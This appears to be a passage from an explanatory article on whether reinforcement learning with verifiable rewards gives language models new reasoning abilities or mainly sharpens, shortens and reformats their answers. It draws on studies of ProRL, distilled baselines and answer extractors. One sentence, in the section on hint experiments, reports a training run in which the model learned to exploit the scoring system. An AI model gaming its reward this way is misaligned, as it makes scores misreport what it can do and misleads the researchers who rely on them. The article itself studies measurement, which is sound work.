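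Even these small numbers may be too high. The starting model may solve some of the 115 problems about once in a thousand attempts, and it would have a 64% chance of solving each of those at least once in a fresh 1,024. A second run of the starting model on the whole set would probably solve a few problems too, so that run is the natural control for the 9 and the 11.

Some of the 115 problems may also have come up during ProRL's training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues drew them from two collections, one of which, DeepScaleR, supplied ProRL's 40,000 mathematics problems. If some did come up, the model learned nothing from most of them, presumably because every answer in the group sampled for each problem failed and the algorithm dropped the problem.

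### Reading puzzle answers as the model wrote them

However, mathematics may be the wrong place to look for expansion. According to Wu and colleagues, the ProRL team argued that starting models have already had so much mathematical training that little is left to discover, and that expansion appears in areas where those models struggle, such as Reasoning Gym. The counts above exclude the puzzles, so they do not test this argument.

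When Wu and colleagues ran the starting model on the puzzles, its answers often weren't in the format the verifiers expected, while ProRL's generally were. They rewrote the prompts to make the required format clearer. For some tasks, they asked the starting model to box its answer, as it usually did, instead of putting it in tags. They also replaced the single extraction rule with a sequence of rules that look first for answer tags, then for the last box, and finally for any text after the marker that ends the model's reasoning.

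Several puzzles needed repairs of their own:

| Puzzle | Expected form | What the starting model often wrote | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| dice | A plain fraction such as 1/2 | A LaTeX fraction | Put the answer and the key into LaTeX |
| prime_factorization | Factors joined by × | LaTeX signs, powers, or a whole equation such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 | Convert the signs, write out the powers, keep the right-hand side |
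| palindrome_generation | An unbroken string | Letters with spaces between them | Delete the spaces |
| advanced_geometry | A decimal | LaTeX fractions and roots, or an unfinished sum | Convert and calculate to three decimals |
| power_function | Computer notation such as 1.5e5 | 1.5 × 10⁵ | Convert the notation |
| arc_1d | Digits with spaces between them | Digits run together | Extract the digits and insert spaces |
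| boxnet | A list in JSON, a text format for structured data | A single entry, nested values, or extra markup | Strip the markup, rebuild the list, pick one of the nested values |

Most of these mistakes have nothing to do with reasoning. A model that writes "k h g a g h k" has still written a palindrome, and one that writes repeated factors as a power has still factorized the number. After the repairs, the starting model solves 98.0% of the standard prime factorization puzzles on its first attempt, compared with 100% for ProRL. If the starting model was boxing nearly all of its answers, as *Scaling Up RL* found on easy arithmetic, its unrepaired score would have been close to zero, and nearly all of the improvement on this puzzle would have been format gain.

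Wu and colleagues report only the scores from after the repairs, so it is impossible to tell how much of the puzzle gain came from format. Comparing their scores with NVIDIA's would not show this either, because the prompts changed along with the extraction.

The repairs are also uneven. The main extraction sequence applies to both models, but the conversion to LaTeX on the dice puzzle applies only to the starting model, and most of the other repairs target mistakes that the starting model tends to make. This may be fair, since ProRL had already learned the expected forms, but correct answers from ProRL could still be scored as zero if they contain other kinds of format errors.

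Two of the repairs do more than read the model's answer. If the starting model leaves a geometry answer as 2√16 + 5√4 − 3, the program calculates the result, 15, completing a step the model omitted. On boxnet, a planning puzzle, the program may take the first of several values the model supplied, which could turn a muddled answer into a correct one or pick the wrong value from a sound answer.

### Where the starting model catches up

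After the repairs, Wu and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of samples for 15 puzzles, counting harder versions separately. They chose puzzles to illustrate three patterns, so the number of puzzles in each group doesn't show how common that pattern is across the library. The table lists the three puzzles on which the starting model overtakes ProRL, the three on which it stays behind, and three of the nine on which it catches up.

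| Puzzle | Start, 1 sample | ProRL, 1 sample | Most samples shown | Start, most samples | ProRL, most samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| palindrome_generation | 15.4% | 92.3% | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |
| graph_color_hard | 12.0% | 96.0% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| advanced_geometry_hard | 15.7% | 55.1% | 4,096 | 100% | 100% |
| leg_counting | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| family_relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 1,024 | 100% | 88.0% |
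| power_function | 46.5% | 62.4% | 1,024 | 100% | 90.1% |
| arc_1d | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| graph_color_vertex20 | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |

On the nine puzzles where the two models draw level, training produced sharpening. The improvement is often very large and matters to users, since 96% on a first attempt is far more useful than 12%, but the starting model could already produce a correct answer to every test puzzle. The dice puzzles are the extreme case, because an evaluation that stopped at 256 samples would have recorded an expansion on nearly two-thirds of them, even with the repairs.

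The results on the three puzzles where ProRL is overtaken raise a different doubt. On leg_counting, ProRL solves 30.0% with either 2 or 1,024 samples. On power_function, its coverage stays at 90.1% from 8 samples to 1,024. Such flat coverage could mean that the trained model keeps giving the same wrong answers, which would fit the drop in answer entropy on the mathematics benchmarks. But a systematic format failure would also produce it, and the repairs were designed mainly around the other model's mistakes. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, but reading ProRL's rejected answers would.

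### The three puzzles on which ProRL keeps its lead

ProRL's most dramatic result is on graph_color_vertex20, a task in which the model must assign colours to the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The starting model scores zero with one or two samples, while ProRL scores 88.1% with one. With 4,096 samples, the starting model reaches 90.1%, and its score is still rising when the published curve ends there. The dice curve was at 86% at the same point and reached 100% when the number of samples doubled. It would be unsurprising if this curve did the same.

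The curve also rises oddly, by 4 points between 512 and 1,024 samples and then by 36 between 1,024 and 2,048. With fixed settings, a puzzle is less likely to be solved for the first time on a later attempt than on an earlier one, so on average a doubling can add at most twice as much as the previous doubling, or 8 points here. Chance could produce a 36-point jump on a small set of puzzles, but only rarely, so the final figures on this curve deserve some caution.

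On arc_1d, where the model must work out a rule and apply it to a row of digits, ProRL's advantage shrinks from 30 points at 32 samples to 11 at 2,048.

Boxnet is the strongest case for expansion of the three. ProRL's lead over the starting model stays between about 11 and 15 points from 16 samples to 16,384. This counts as expansion at 16,384 samples, though the starting model may still be able to solve the extra puzzles with more samples. At the upper end of this range, the starting model needs about 32 times as many samples to match ProRL. Its coverage at 8,192 samples (33.2%) is close to ProRL's at 256 (32.5%), and its coverage at 16,384 (34.5%) is close to ProRL's at 512 (34.3%). When success rates are low, a uniform 32-fold increase in the rate of accepted answers would produce the same pair of curves.

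Wu and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why ProRL keeps its lead. One is that training makes the model better at combining skills it already has. The starting model may get individual steps right but seldom all of them in the same answer. If a puzzle needs 20 correct steps and each succeeds independently 80% of the time, only about 1% of answers are completely correct. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, about 82% are.

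The other hypothesis is that training makes answers conform more reliably to the required format. Wu and colleagues measured the lead after the repairs, so format can explain it only through failures that the repairs miss. Such failures are unlikely in graph colouring. The starting model solves every puzzle in the 15-point version within 512 samples, so the program can evidently read its answers, and the larger version requires the same kind of answer. Format could still explain the lead on boxnet and arc_1d, because both needed heavy cleaning. But it would explain the whole boxnet gap only if the repaired extractor accepted the starting model's correct answers about a thirtieth as often as ProRL's, which a reader could check from a few hundred outputs. Later experiments that directly train models to combine skills are a better test of the first hypothesis.

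Apart from extraction, the two models differ in their training on these puzzles. The NVIDIA team trained ProRL on 37,000 Reasoning Gym puzzles with the library's own verifiers, and used graph colouring as one of the validation tasks that guided the run. The starting model had no such training and had to learn the rules of each puzzle from the prompt. ProRL's lead could come from familiarity with these particular puzzles, which is real learning but narrower than a general expansion of reasoning.

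Puzzles absent from training would be a fairer test, and Stojanovski and colleagues tried some with a different model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. After training on other games, its score on a held-out game rose from 0% to 3.3%, which they interpret as a sign that training can create entirely new reasoning abilities. The test ran 50 problems three times, so 3.3% is about five successes in 150 attempts. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised the geometry score more, from 0.8% to 23.2%. Some of that gain may be reasoning that carries over, but all tasks in the library use the same answer tags, and the training included a separate reward for correct formatting. A model that learned to use the tags on algorithmic puzzles would therefore score better in geometry without having learned any geometry.

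## What changes when the starting model is a distilled one?

ProRL's starting model learned to reason by imitating a much stronger model, and most open RLVR projects also begin from a distilled model. Distillation helps a small model solve more problems but also teaches it to write very long answers, which may exceed a token limit. A study's conclusion about reinforcement learning therefore depends on which earlier checkpoint it uses for comparison and how many tokens it allows that checkpoint.

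### The R1 distilled models

DeepSeek-AI distilled these models from DeepSeek-R1. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the teacher's training began with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and its first stage of reinforcement learning allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens.

In distillation, a teacher model generates solutions and the student learns to predict them token by token. Yue and colleagues compare this to ordinary instruction tuning, with long reasoning traces in place of short responses. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on R1's traces. The student receives no reward during distillation, but its teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, so the student already has some of the effect of reinforcement learning before an RLVR run begins.

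The team released the distilled models to make capable reasoning cheaper to run and to help researchers study it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examined 20 publicly released RLVR models. Thirteen started from an R1 distilled model, and eight of those started from the smallest one, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

A small model that already reasons fairly well is a convenient starting point because it takes little compute to train and GRPO can learn only from problems that the model sometimes solves. Yue and colleagues add that open projects on programming and visual problems usually start from tuned models because training directly from a pretrained one is unstable and less effective.

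### Which model is the baseline?

Each of these projects produces the last model in a chain. For Skywork-OR1-7B, the chain starts with the pretrained model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, followed by the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and a paper might call either one "the base model". Suppose that, with equal numbers of samples, the pretrained model solves 50 of 100 problems, the distilled model 70 and the finished model 66 (invented figures). The finished model solves 16 more problems than the pretrained model but 4 fewer than the distilled one. Anyone who used the pretrained model as the baseline would credit reinforcement learning with an expansion that came entirely from distillation.

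Yue and colleagues avoid this by using the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began as their baseline, which is a pretrained model for mathematics and a tuned model for code and images. This rule still leaves a choice of baseline when a project trains in several released stages. ProRL v2 continued from ProRL v1, but Yang compares it with the original distilled model, so the measured change covers both runs.

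Distillation can greatly increase coverage. Yue and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the pretrained model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and two models derived from it, the official instruction-tuned version and Oat-Zero-7B, which another team had trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the pretrained model's, whereas the RLVR models in the paper's mathematics tests fell behind their starting models as k grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation introduces reasoning patterns that the pretrained model lacked.

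Some of that gap could still come from scoring. The pretrained model had no solved examples in its prompt, and in earlier experiments its MATH-500 score ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the prompt. However, Yue and colleagues observed that pretrained models produce correctly formatted answers if sampled enough, so occasional format errors should matter less at large k. Their limit of 16,384 tokens per answer was also more likely to lower the distilled model's score, because that model writes longer answers. Most of the gap at large k is therefore more likely to come from a real gain from distillation than from scoring.

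Using the distilled model as the baseline excludes the gain from distillation. But the distilled model has its own faults, and correcting them then counts as improvement from reinforcement learning. For example, ProRL's starting model put its puzzle answers in boxes when the instructions asked for tags. A more widespread fault is that distilled models often run out of tokens before giving an answer.

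### What a student copies from its teacher

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (*ReJump*, 2025) studied how distillation changes the reasoning inside an answer. They used a language model to convert each written solution into a tree of partial results and a list of the moves between them (calculating, checking or backtracking). They measured how closely Qwen2.5-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B each resembled DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24.

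| Similarity to DeepSeek-R1 (1 = identical) | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of moves, MATH-500 | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Shape of the tree, MATH-500 | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| Pattern of moves, Game of 24 | 0.873 | 0.905 |
| Shape of the tree, Game of 24 | 0.360 | 0.426 |

On MATH-500, the student picked up the teacher's habits of checking and changing course, but its way of breaking problems into parts hardly changed. The distilled models explored, checked and backtracked more than before, yet their success rate, the share of candidate solutions within an answer that are correct, did not improve. This rate is different from the model's score.

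These measurements are approximate. Zeng and colleagues checked their conversion by hand on MATH-500 solutions from two large reasoning models and found it was right about 80% of the time. The similarity measures also ignore what each step contains.

If a distilled model's candidates are no more accurate than before, it can only improve by trying more of them, which uses more tokens. Suppose each candidate takes 2,000 tokens and has a 30% chance of being correct, independently of the others, and the model recognises a correct one when it finds it. The chance of success is 30% with one candidate, 76% with four and 94% with eight. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, the model has to stop after four. Extra exploration that helps when the budget is large can therefore hurt when it is small, which is an obvious problem for reinforcement learning under a token limit to correct.

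### Splitting a gain into finishing, reliability and reach

Yang measured how much of the improvement from RLVR comes from correcting this fault. The 20 trained models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and each started from a thinking model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Of these, 13 began from R1 distilled models, four from OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, which also had supervised training on mathematical reasoning, and three from Qwen3 models. Yang presents such starting models as a case that Yue and colleagues had left open, although the programming tests by Yue and colleagues included DeepCoder-14B, which began from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

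The main tests were 300 physics problems and MATH-500. All 20 recipes (combinations of training data and method) used competition mathematics. Among the recipes with a disclosed data mix, only ProRL v2's had more than about 1% physics. Each model wrote eight answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6, and both models in a pair had the same prompt and answer checker. Yang scored the models at token budgets of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, at the limit used in training (the training cap), and at the next larger budget, up to 64,000.

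Let f be the share of answers that finish within the budget and a the share of finished answers that the checker accepts. The single-attempt score is f × a. With 0 marking the starting model and 1 the trained model, the change in score splits into two parts:

Finishing = (f₁ − f₀) × a₁

Reliability = f₀ × (a₁ − a₀)

Suppose training raises the share of answers that are finished from 60% to 90%, and accuracy on finished answers from 50% to 55%. The score rises from 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.300 to 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.495. Finishing more answers accounts for 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 of the increase, and higher accuracy on finished answers accounts for 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030.

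The interaction between the two improvements adds another 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, which Yang counts as finishing. Counting it as reliability would change the split to 0.150 and 0.045. Reliability also includes any format gain.

Reach covers problems that one model solves and the other appears unable to solve. A starting model "leaves a problem unsolved" if it finishes all eight answers and gets all eight wrong. For a set of n problems,

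Reach = (1/n) × [sum of the trained model's success rates on problems the starting model leaves unsolved − sum of the starting model's success rates on problems the trained model leaves unsolved]

The subtraction allows for chance, because either model can fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves. Suppose that, in a set of 300 problems, the starting model leaves three unsolved that the trained model solves in 4, 1 and 1 of its eight answers. Those success rates add up to 0.75. If the starting model solves two of the trained model's unsolved problems once each, its success rates on them add up to 0.25. Subtracting this from 0.75 leaves 0.50, so reach is 0.50/300, or about 0.17 percentage points. Yang calculates finishing on the problems that the starting model solves at least once, and adjusts reliability so that the three parts add up exactly to the change in score.

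### When tokens are short

At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the starting models finished between 12% and 65% of their physics answers and between 56% and 90% of their MATH-500 answers. Changes in how often the models finished accounted for 82% of the change in score over both benchmarks (95% interval, 77% to 86%). The share was 71% on physics and 92% on MATH-500, where finished answers were usually right already.

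Yang let the models write longer answers to test whether the starting models could solve the problems they had left unfinished. Yang used four of the eight answers to select problems on which the trained model finished more often and scored higher, then scored the models on the other four so that lucky answers in the first four couldn't inflate the result.

| Problems picked at | Trained model, same budget | Starting model, same budget | Starting model, 64,000 tokens |
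|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 68% | 44% | 80% |
| 8,000 tokens | 65% | 38% | 59% |

With 64,000 tokens, the starting models did better than the trained models at 4,000 and nearly matched them at 8,000. Most of the trained models' advantage on these problems was therefore that they used fewer tokens.

The 82% is a share of all changes in score, with losses counted by their size, so it is not a share of the improvement. It also does not carry over to the published gains. The developers reported scores with much larger budgets, about 32,000 tokens for 18 of the 20 models and 90,000 for the other two, and the starting models finish far more of their answers at those lengths.

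A small token budget can also make a trained model look worse than it is, because training with a high token cap tends to lengthen answers. QuestA and two Polaris models scored below their starting models on physics at 16,000 tokens, but not at the caps used in their training. Yang therefore recommends comparing each trained model with its starting model at or above the training cap.

### At the budget used in training

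The table shows physics results for eight of the 20 models, each at about its own training cap. The last four columns are in percentage points, and some rows are off by a tenth of a point because of rounding.

| Trained model | Starting model | Cap (tokens) | Answers finished, before → after | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 4,000 | 21% → 21% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
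| ProRL v2 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 8,000 | 45% → 99% | 20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek | R1-Distill-1.5B | 16,000 | 82% → 98% | 6.3 | 3.2 | −0.3 | 9.2 |
| e3 | Qwen3-1.7B | 16,000 | 84% → 92% | 4.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 3.4 |
| DeepMath | R1-Distill-1.5B | 24,000 | 94% → 99% | 2.5 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 8.4 |
| QuestA | OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 24,000 | 98% → 81% | −3.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 24,000 | 98% → 97% | −0.9 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
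| Polaris-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 48,000 | 99% → 90% | −2.7 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The starting models in the first four rows often hit the token cap before finishing their answers. ProRL v2 has by far the largest gain in the study, and finishing accounts for all of it. The model now finishes many hard problems that the starting model left incomplete, and these lower its average accuracy, so the negative reliability figure doesn't mean that it reasons worse than before. When Yang measured reliability only on problems that both models finish at least seven times in eight, reliability contributed 2.3 points and finishing contributed 15.5.

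That result applies to a limit of 8,000 tokens, but NVIDIA and the group that rescored ProRL both reported scores at about 32,000. The same starting model finishes 95% of its physics answers within 28,000 tokens, so finishing more answers can explain only a small part of any physics gain at that length. It may explain more of the gain on hard mathematics, because the starting model finishes only 80% of its answers to 276 recent contest problems within 28,000 tokens.

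The other 16 starting models finished at least 93% of their physics answers within the token cap, so they had little to gain from finishing more. Reliability rose in all 16 pairs, by 3.2 points on average, while finishing contributed only 0.2 points. Reliability still rose in all 16 when Yang used only problems that both models finish, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 12. On the contest problems, where the starting model finished at least 90% of its answers, reliability measured this way rose by 8.1 points, while finishing fell by 1.1. So a shortage of tokens can't explain these gains.

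Format explains only roughly 8% to 30% of the reliability gain, by two estimates. Yang took 40 problems on which the starting model was right in one to four of its eight answers and the trained model was right more often. In 12 of them (30%), the right and wrong answers differed only in form or grading. Rescoring with a language model as judge reduced the reliability gain by about 8%.

For the other 28 problems, one language model identified the step that made the trained model's answer right and the starting model's wrong, and a second looked for that step in the starting model's other answers. The second model judged 26 of the steps decisive and found all 26. Since the starting model had solved each of these problems at least once, its correct answers would be expected to contain the step. The stronger evidence is that its wrong answers also contained the step on all 26 problems, although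 on 17 they failed to carry it through. This fits sharpening, in which the trained model more reliably completes reasoning that the starting model had already begun. No human checked the language models' judgments.

Yang (*What Outcome RL Buys*) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on physics with a cap of about 12,000 tokens. Its score on 87 hard problems kept out of training rose from 16% to 26%. The share of answers it finished rose from 39% to 69%, but accuracy on finished answers stayed at 38%. A shorter run with a cap of about 16,000 tokens increased the share finished by less, and raised accuracy by 3.5 points on problems the model finished both before and after training. That was a single run, but it suggests that the token limit partly determines what the model learns from reinforcement learning.

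### Problems that only the trained model solves

Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points for any model on any of four test sets: the main physics problems, MATH-500, the contest problems and a harder set of 671 physics problems. On the main physics set, it averaged 0.3 points over the 20 models.

Most of the apparent new successes disappeared when checked further. Yang examined 121 cases from four starting models in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem within a budget of 16,000 tokens. The starting model solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts. In 22 others, the difference disappeared when both models wrote new answers, and in 9 the answers differed only in form, which left 3. Another 23 cases at the training caps yielded 2 more, so 5 of the 144 cases (3.5%) remained. Two of those five came from ProRL v2.

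For models trained with a tight cap, though, low reach results partly from how "unsolved" is defined. A problem counts as unsolved only if the starting model finishes all eight answers, and ProRL's starting model seldom does so within 8,000 tokens. Only 34 of the 800 main physics and MATH-500 problems counted as unsolved, and none of the contest problems did. ProRL v2 therefore could not show positive reach on the contest set, whatever it had learned.

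ProRL v2's physics reach would rise from about zero to 6.7 points, more than a third of its gain, if problems also counted as unsolved when the starting model gave no correct answer but left some answers unfinished. Across ProRL v2, Open-RS3 and JustRL-DeepSeek, Yang found 84 such cases in which the trained model succeeded at least once. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved only 37 of them. In another 31, they finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, although the trained model solved only 5 of those 31 in at least half its attempts. So the evidence against expansion is weaker for ProRL v2 than its reach of about zero suggests.

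Using only eight samples also leaves many solvable problems looking unsolved, which should produce more false signs of expansion than a larger sample would. But reach is based on single-attempt success rates, so a problem that the trained model solves once in a thousand attempts, and the starting model never solves, would add almost nothing to it. The results therefore provide little evidence about coverage over thousands of samples, where ProRL keeps its lead on the boxnet puzzles.

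The main physics set may also have been too easy to reveal new abilities, since Yang kept only problems that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking could sometimes solve. But the harder set of 671 problems had no such filter, and reach there was still between −0.6 and 1.8 points, so filtering is unlikely to be the main reason for the low figures.

The harder set provides some evidence of expansion. Yang drew 24 more samples on problems that only one model in a pair had solved, bringing the total to 32 from each model. Over 19 pairs, the trained models again solved 162 problems that the starting models still failed, while the reverse was true of 70. The trained models therefore had a surplus of about five problems per pair.

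QuestA and KnowRL had the highest reach on this set. Each QuestA training prompt included part of a reference solution, and most KnowRL training prompts included hints. On 10 problems, QuestA succeeded in at least four of eight attempts where its starting model had failed all eight. KnowRL, which shares that starting model, did the same on 9 problems, including six of QuestA's 10. When a language model compared the answers with the official ones, 13 of these 19 successes needed no correction. KnowRL trained on QuestA's problems, so the training problems may matter more than the hints.

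Yang's own smaller experiment tested five ways of giving hints that supplied the physical set-up of hard problems, such as which quantities and effects matter. In one run, the model learned to exploit the scoring system, so the result was unusable. None of the other four runs showed a gain over ordinary reinforcement learning on problems kept out of training, though the test could have missed gains below about 3 points.

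The study is a single-author preprint dated 27 October 2026, and its 20 pairs share seven starting models, so they aren't 20 independent tests. However, Yang released the code and result tables, and registered predictions for ten of the models before generating their answers. One prediction, that reliability would rise by less than 3 points on average, held for physics and MATH-500 combined but failed for physics alone.

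### Is finishing in time a reasoning skill?

Yang counts finishing as changed behaviour rather than new knowledge, but concedes that the two cannot be fully separated, because committing to the right approach is a skill. Abandoning a hopeless method early, or no longer checking a result that is already secure, requires good judgement about the problem. Training also has a large practical benefit for anyone who pays by the token. On the problems picked at 4,000 tokens, the starting models needed a much bigger budget to match the trained ones.

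In the 8B experiment, training halved the number of hesitation words, such as "wait" and "actually", in the model's answers. Accuracy stayed the same on problems that the model finished both before and after training. Using fewer of these words without losing accuracy is useful, but it doesn't show that the model could now solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Giving the starting model a larger token budget tests it in much the same way as drawing more samples. If it solves the problem with either, it already had the ability but needed more compute to use it. Gains from finishing more answers within the token budget eventually run out. ProRL v2 already completes 99% of its physics answers within 8,000 tokens, so almost any further improvement at that budget has to come from getting more answers right.

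## How much of the gain over pretrained models comes from scoring?

Pretrained models are especially prone to scoring errors because they have not yet been trained to answer a question, stop, and put the result where an extractor can find it. Several groups have estimated how much of the improvement after reinforcement learning comes from learning these habits. Their estimates range from almost nothing to more than four-fifths, depending on the model, the prompt and the extractor. Nearly all of these estimates are for a single attempt per question.

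### Starting scores that were too low

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers in the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They compared the score each paper reported for its starting model with the same model's score in Qwen's official releases or in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, a standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025). They did not rerun any models. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for their starting models than these references did. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below the starting model's reference score.

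Chandak and colleagues argue that the same improvement could have come without training, from better answer parsing, the recommended sampling temperature, a consistent token limit or a few solved examples in the prompt. The suspected fault differs from paper to paper. According to a summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, one team rewarded a model for confidence in its own answers, but the starting model could not follow the format the team had chosen for GSM8K. When asked for a boxed answer instead, the starting model beat the trained one. Other teams used sampling temperatures that were poorly suited to the starting model, or gave it no solved examples where the official evaluation gave several.

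The clearest case is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness and reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500. A short review by Graphcore Research, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, gives the disputed reference score as 64.3%. The lower figure seems to be an accurate score for a prompt that suits the model badly. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official system prompt, and Liu and colleagues independently got 50.6% with the Qwen-Math template.

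The table compares that prompt with two others, using the same untrained parameters each time. The bare-question scores come from Liu and colleagues. The trained score for the smaller model comes from the one-example study's run on about 1,200 problems.

| MATH-500 score | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, official system prompt | 36.2% | 49.4% |
| Untrained, reply forced to begin "Let's solve this using Python." | 60.4% | 64.4% |
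| Untrained, bare question | 61.8% | 69.0% |
| Trained on correct answers | 73.6% | 78.5% |

For both models, prompting with the question alone recovers about two-thirds of the apparent gain from training. None of these prompts reproduces the remaining 10 to 12 points of improvement.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that putting meaningless Latin filler text in the prompt raised the untrained 7B model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The filler beat every established prompt the team tried, including the one from *A Sober Look*. The team acknowledges that this sensitivity to prompts leads different papers to report different baselines, but maintains that its training results hold under several prompts.

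That last point matters because the audit subtracts one paper's baseline from another paper's trained score, which can't show whether a better prompt would help both models equally. If it raised each by 15 points, the reported starting score would be too low but the gain from training would be correct. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a trained model without examples to a starting model with examples isn't fully fair, but reply that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt. This is a good argument about whether the training was worthwhile, but finding out whether it added ability requires scoring both models under the same conditions.

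*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares both models at the same budget and finds that several headline gains shrink or vanish, though it also concludes that RLVR has made real progress.

Chance can also distort these comparisons, particularly on small tests. If a model with a true accuracy of 50% answers each of the 30 problems on an AIME paper once, its score has a standard error of about 9 points, so two runs with different random seeds can easily differ by 10 points. On MATH-500 the standard error is about 2 points, which is far too small to explain the 15-point disagreement over Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

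### The same outputs read by two extractors

Changing a prompt changes what the model writes, so it can alter the reasoning as well as the format. *Same Answer, New Box*, by Zongye Lyu, avoids this by leaving the outputs alone and changing only the program that reads them. One reading uses a harness extractor, copied from public evaluation code. The other uses a fixed extractor that Lyu wrote to accept an explicitly stated answer from either model, whether it stands in a box, after "the answer is", or on a line of its own. Then

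reported gain = trained score − starting score, both from the harness extractor

fixed gain = trained score − starting score, both from the fixed extractor

format gain = reported gain − fixed gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on 500 school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark by 30.6 points when the extractor read only boxed answers. With the fixed extractor, the same outputs showed a rise of 9.8 points. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. In a typical pair of answers, the starting model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put the same letter in a box.

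Lyu accepted only models trained with RLVR directly from a named pretrained model, with no distillation or instruction tuning in between. The main result covers four such models, all trained on mathematics by the SimpleRL project. Two started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-7B-v0.1. Each model answered up to 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The last two are collections of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. All three tests are out of domain, meaning they fall outside the mathematics used in training.

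The average gain was 22.5 points with the harness extractors but only 4.0 with the fixed extractor. The format share was therefore 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%. It was this high because the trained models used boxes more often. Across a slightly wider set of six pairs, 58.3% of the trained models' readable answers to these tests were in outputs that contained a box, compared with 26.6% of the starting models'. Truncated outputs do not explain this gap, which widened to 81.9% against 34.7% on questions where neither model reached the token limit.

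The 82% comes from 46 comparisons, each between one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one harness extractor. Lyu chose comparisons where the harness extractor reported a clearly positive gain and the fixed extractor could read enough of both models' outputs. Selecting for large reported gains tends to favour cases where the format gain is large, and the share falls when Lyu relaxes the gain requirement.

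| How the share was measured | Format share |
|---|---|
| Main result | 82% |
| Every readable comparison with a non-zero reported gain | 75% |
| Prompt that asks for a boxed answer | 79% |
| Prompt with no such request | 86% |
| Language models as readers instead of the fixed extractor | 77% |
| Harness extractor that reads only boxes (MATH evaluation code) | 85% |
| Harness extractor that also looks for letters in the text (Qwen2.5-Math code) | 56% |

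Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, and its design could have produced the result, so the readers are a useful check. Two language models each read 2,720 outputs without knowing which model had written them or what the correct answer was, and a third settled disagreements. Where the fixed extractor found an answer, the readers agreed with it 98.6% of the time. They also found answers in about a tenth of the outputs where it had found none. These answers were correct more often for the trained models, which is why the readers' estimate is lower. By the criteria Lyu had set in advance, the comparison did not settle whether the two methods differ. No person has checked the readings.

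The last two rows of the table show how much the measured gain depends on the harness extractor, and the ARC-Challenge outputs show this more clearly. The gain is 30.6 points with two extractors that accept only boxed answers and 1.0 with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, while an extractor that looks for a line beginning "Answer:" gives a loss of 1.8. Even the fixed extractor scored the starting model too low here. It found no answer in 56 of that model's 500 outputs, against 7 of the trained model's, often because the starting model had written out an option on its own line. On a sample of 80 ARC-Challenge questions, the language-model readers judged both models to be 90% accurate.

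Trained models can also receive false zeros. The extractor that looks for "Answer:" gave them exactly 0% in most of the out-of-domain comparisons it scored, because they had learned to put their answers in boxes.

The 82% does not estimate how much published gains are overstated, because Lyu wrote the prompts and applied box-reading extractors to benchmarks where the extractors' own repositories do not use them. The SimpleRL team's evaluation script builds on Qwen2.5-Math's code, which reads letters in the text and so misses fewer of the starting model's answers. Still, the same problem could affect many published results. Lyu surveyed 18 recent model releases and found 17 out-of-domain multiple-choice results, at least 13 of which came from reading an answer out of generated text.

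### Where the format gain disappears

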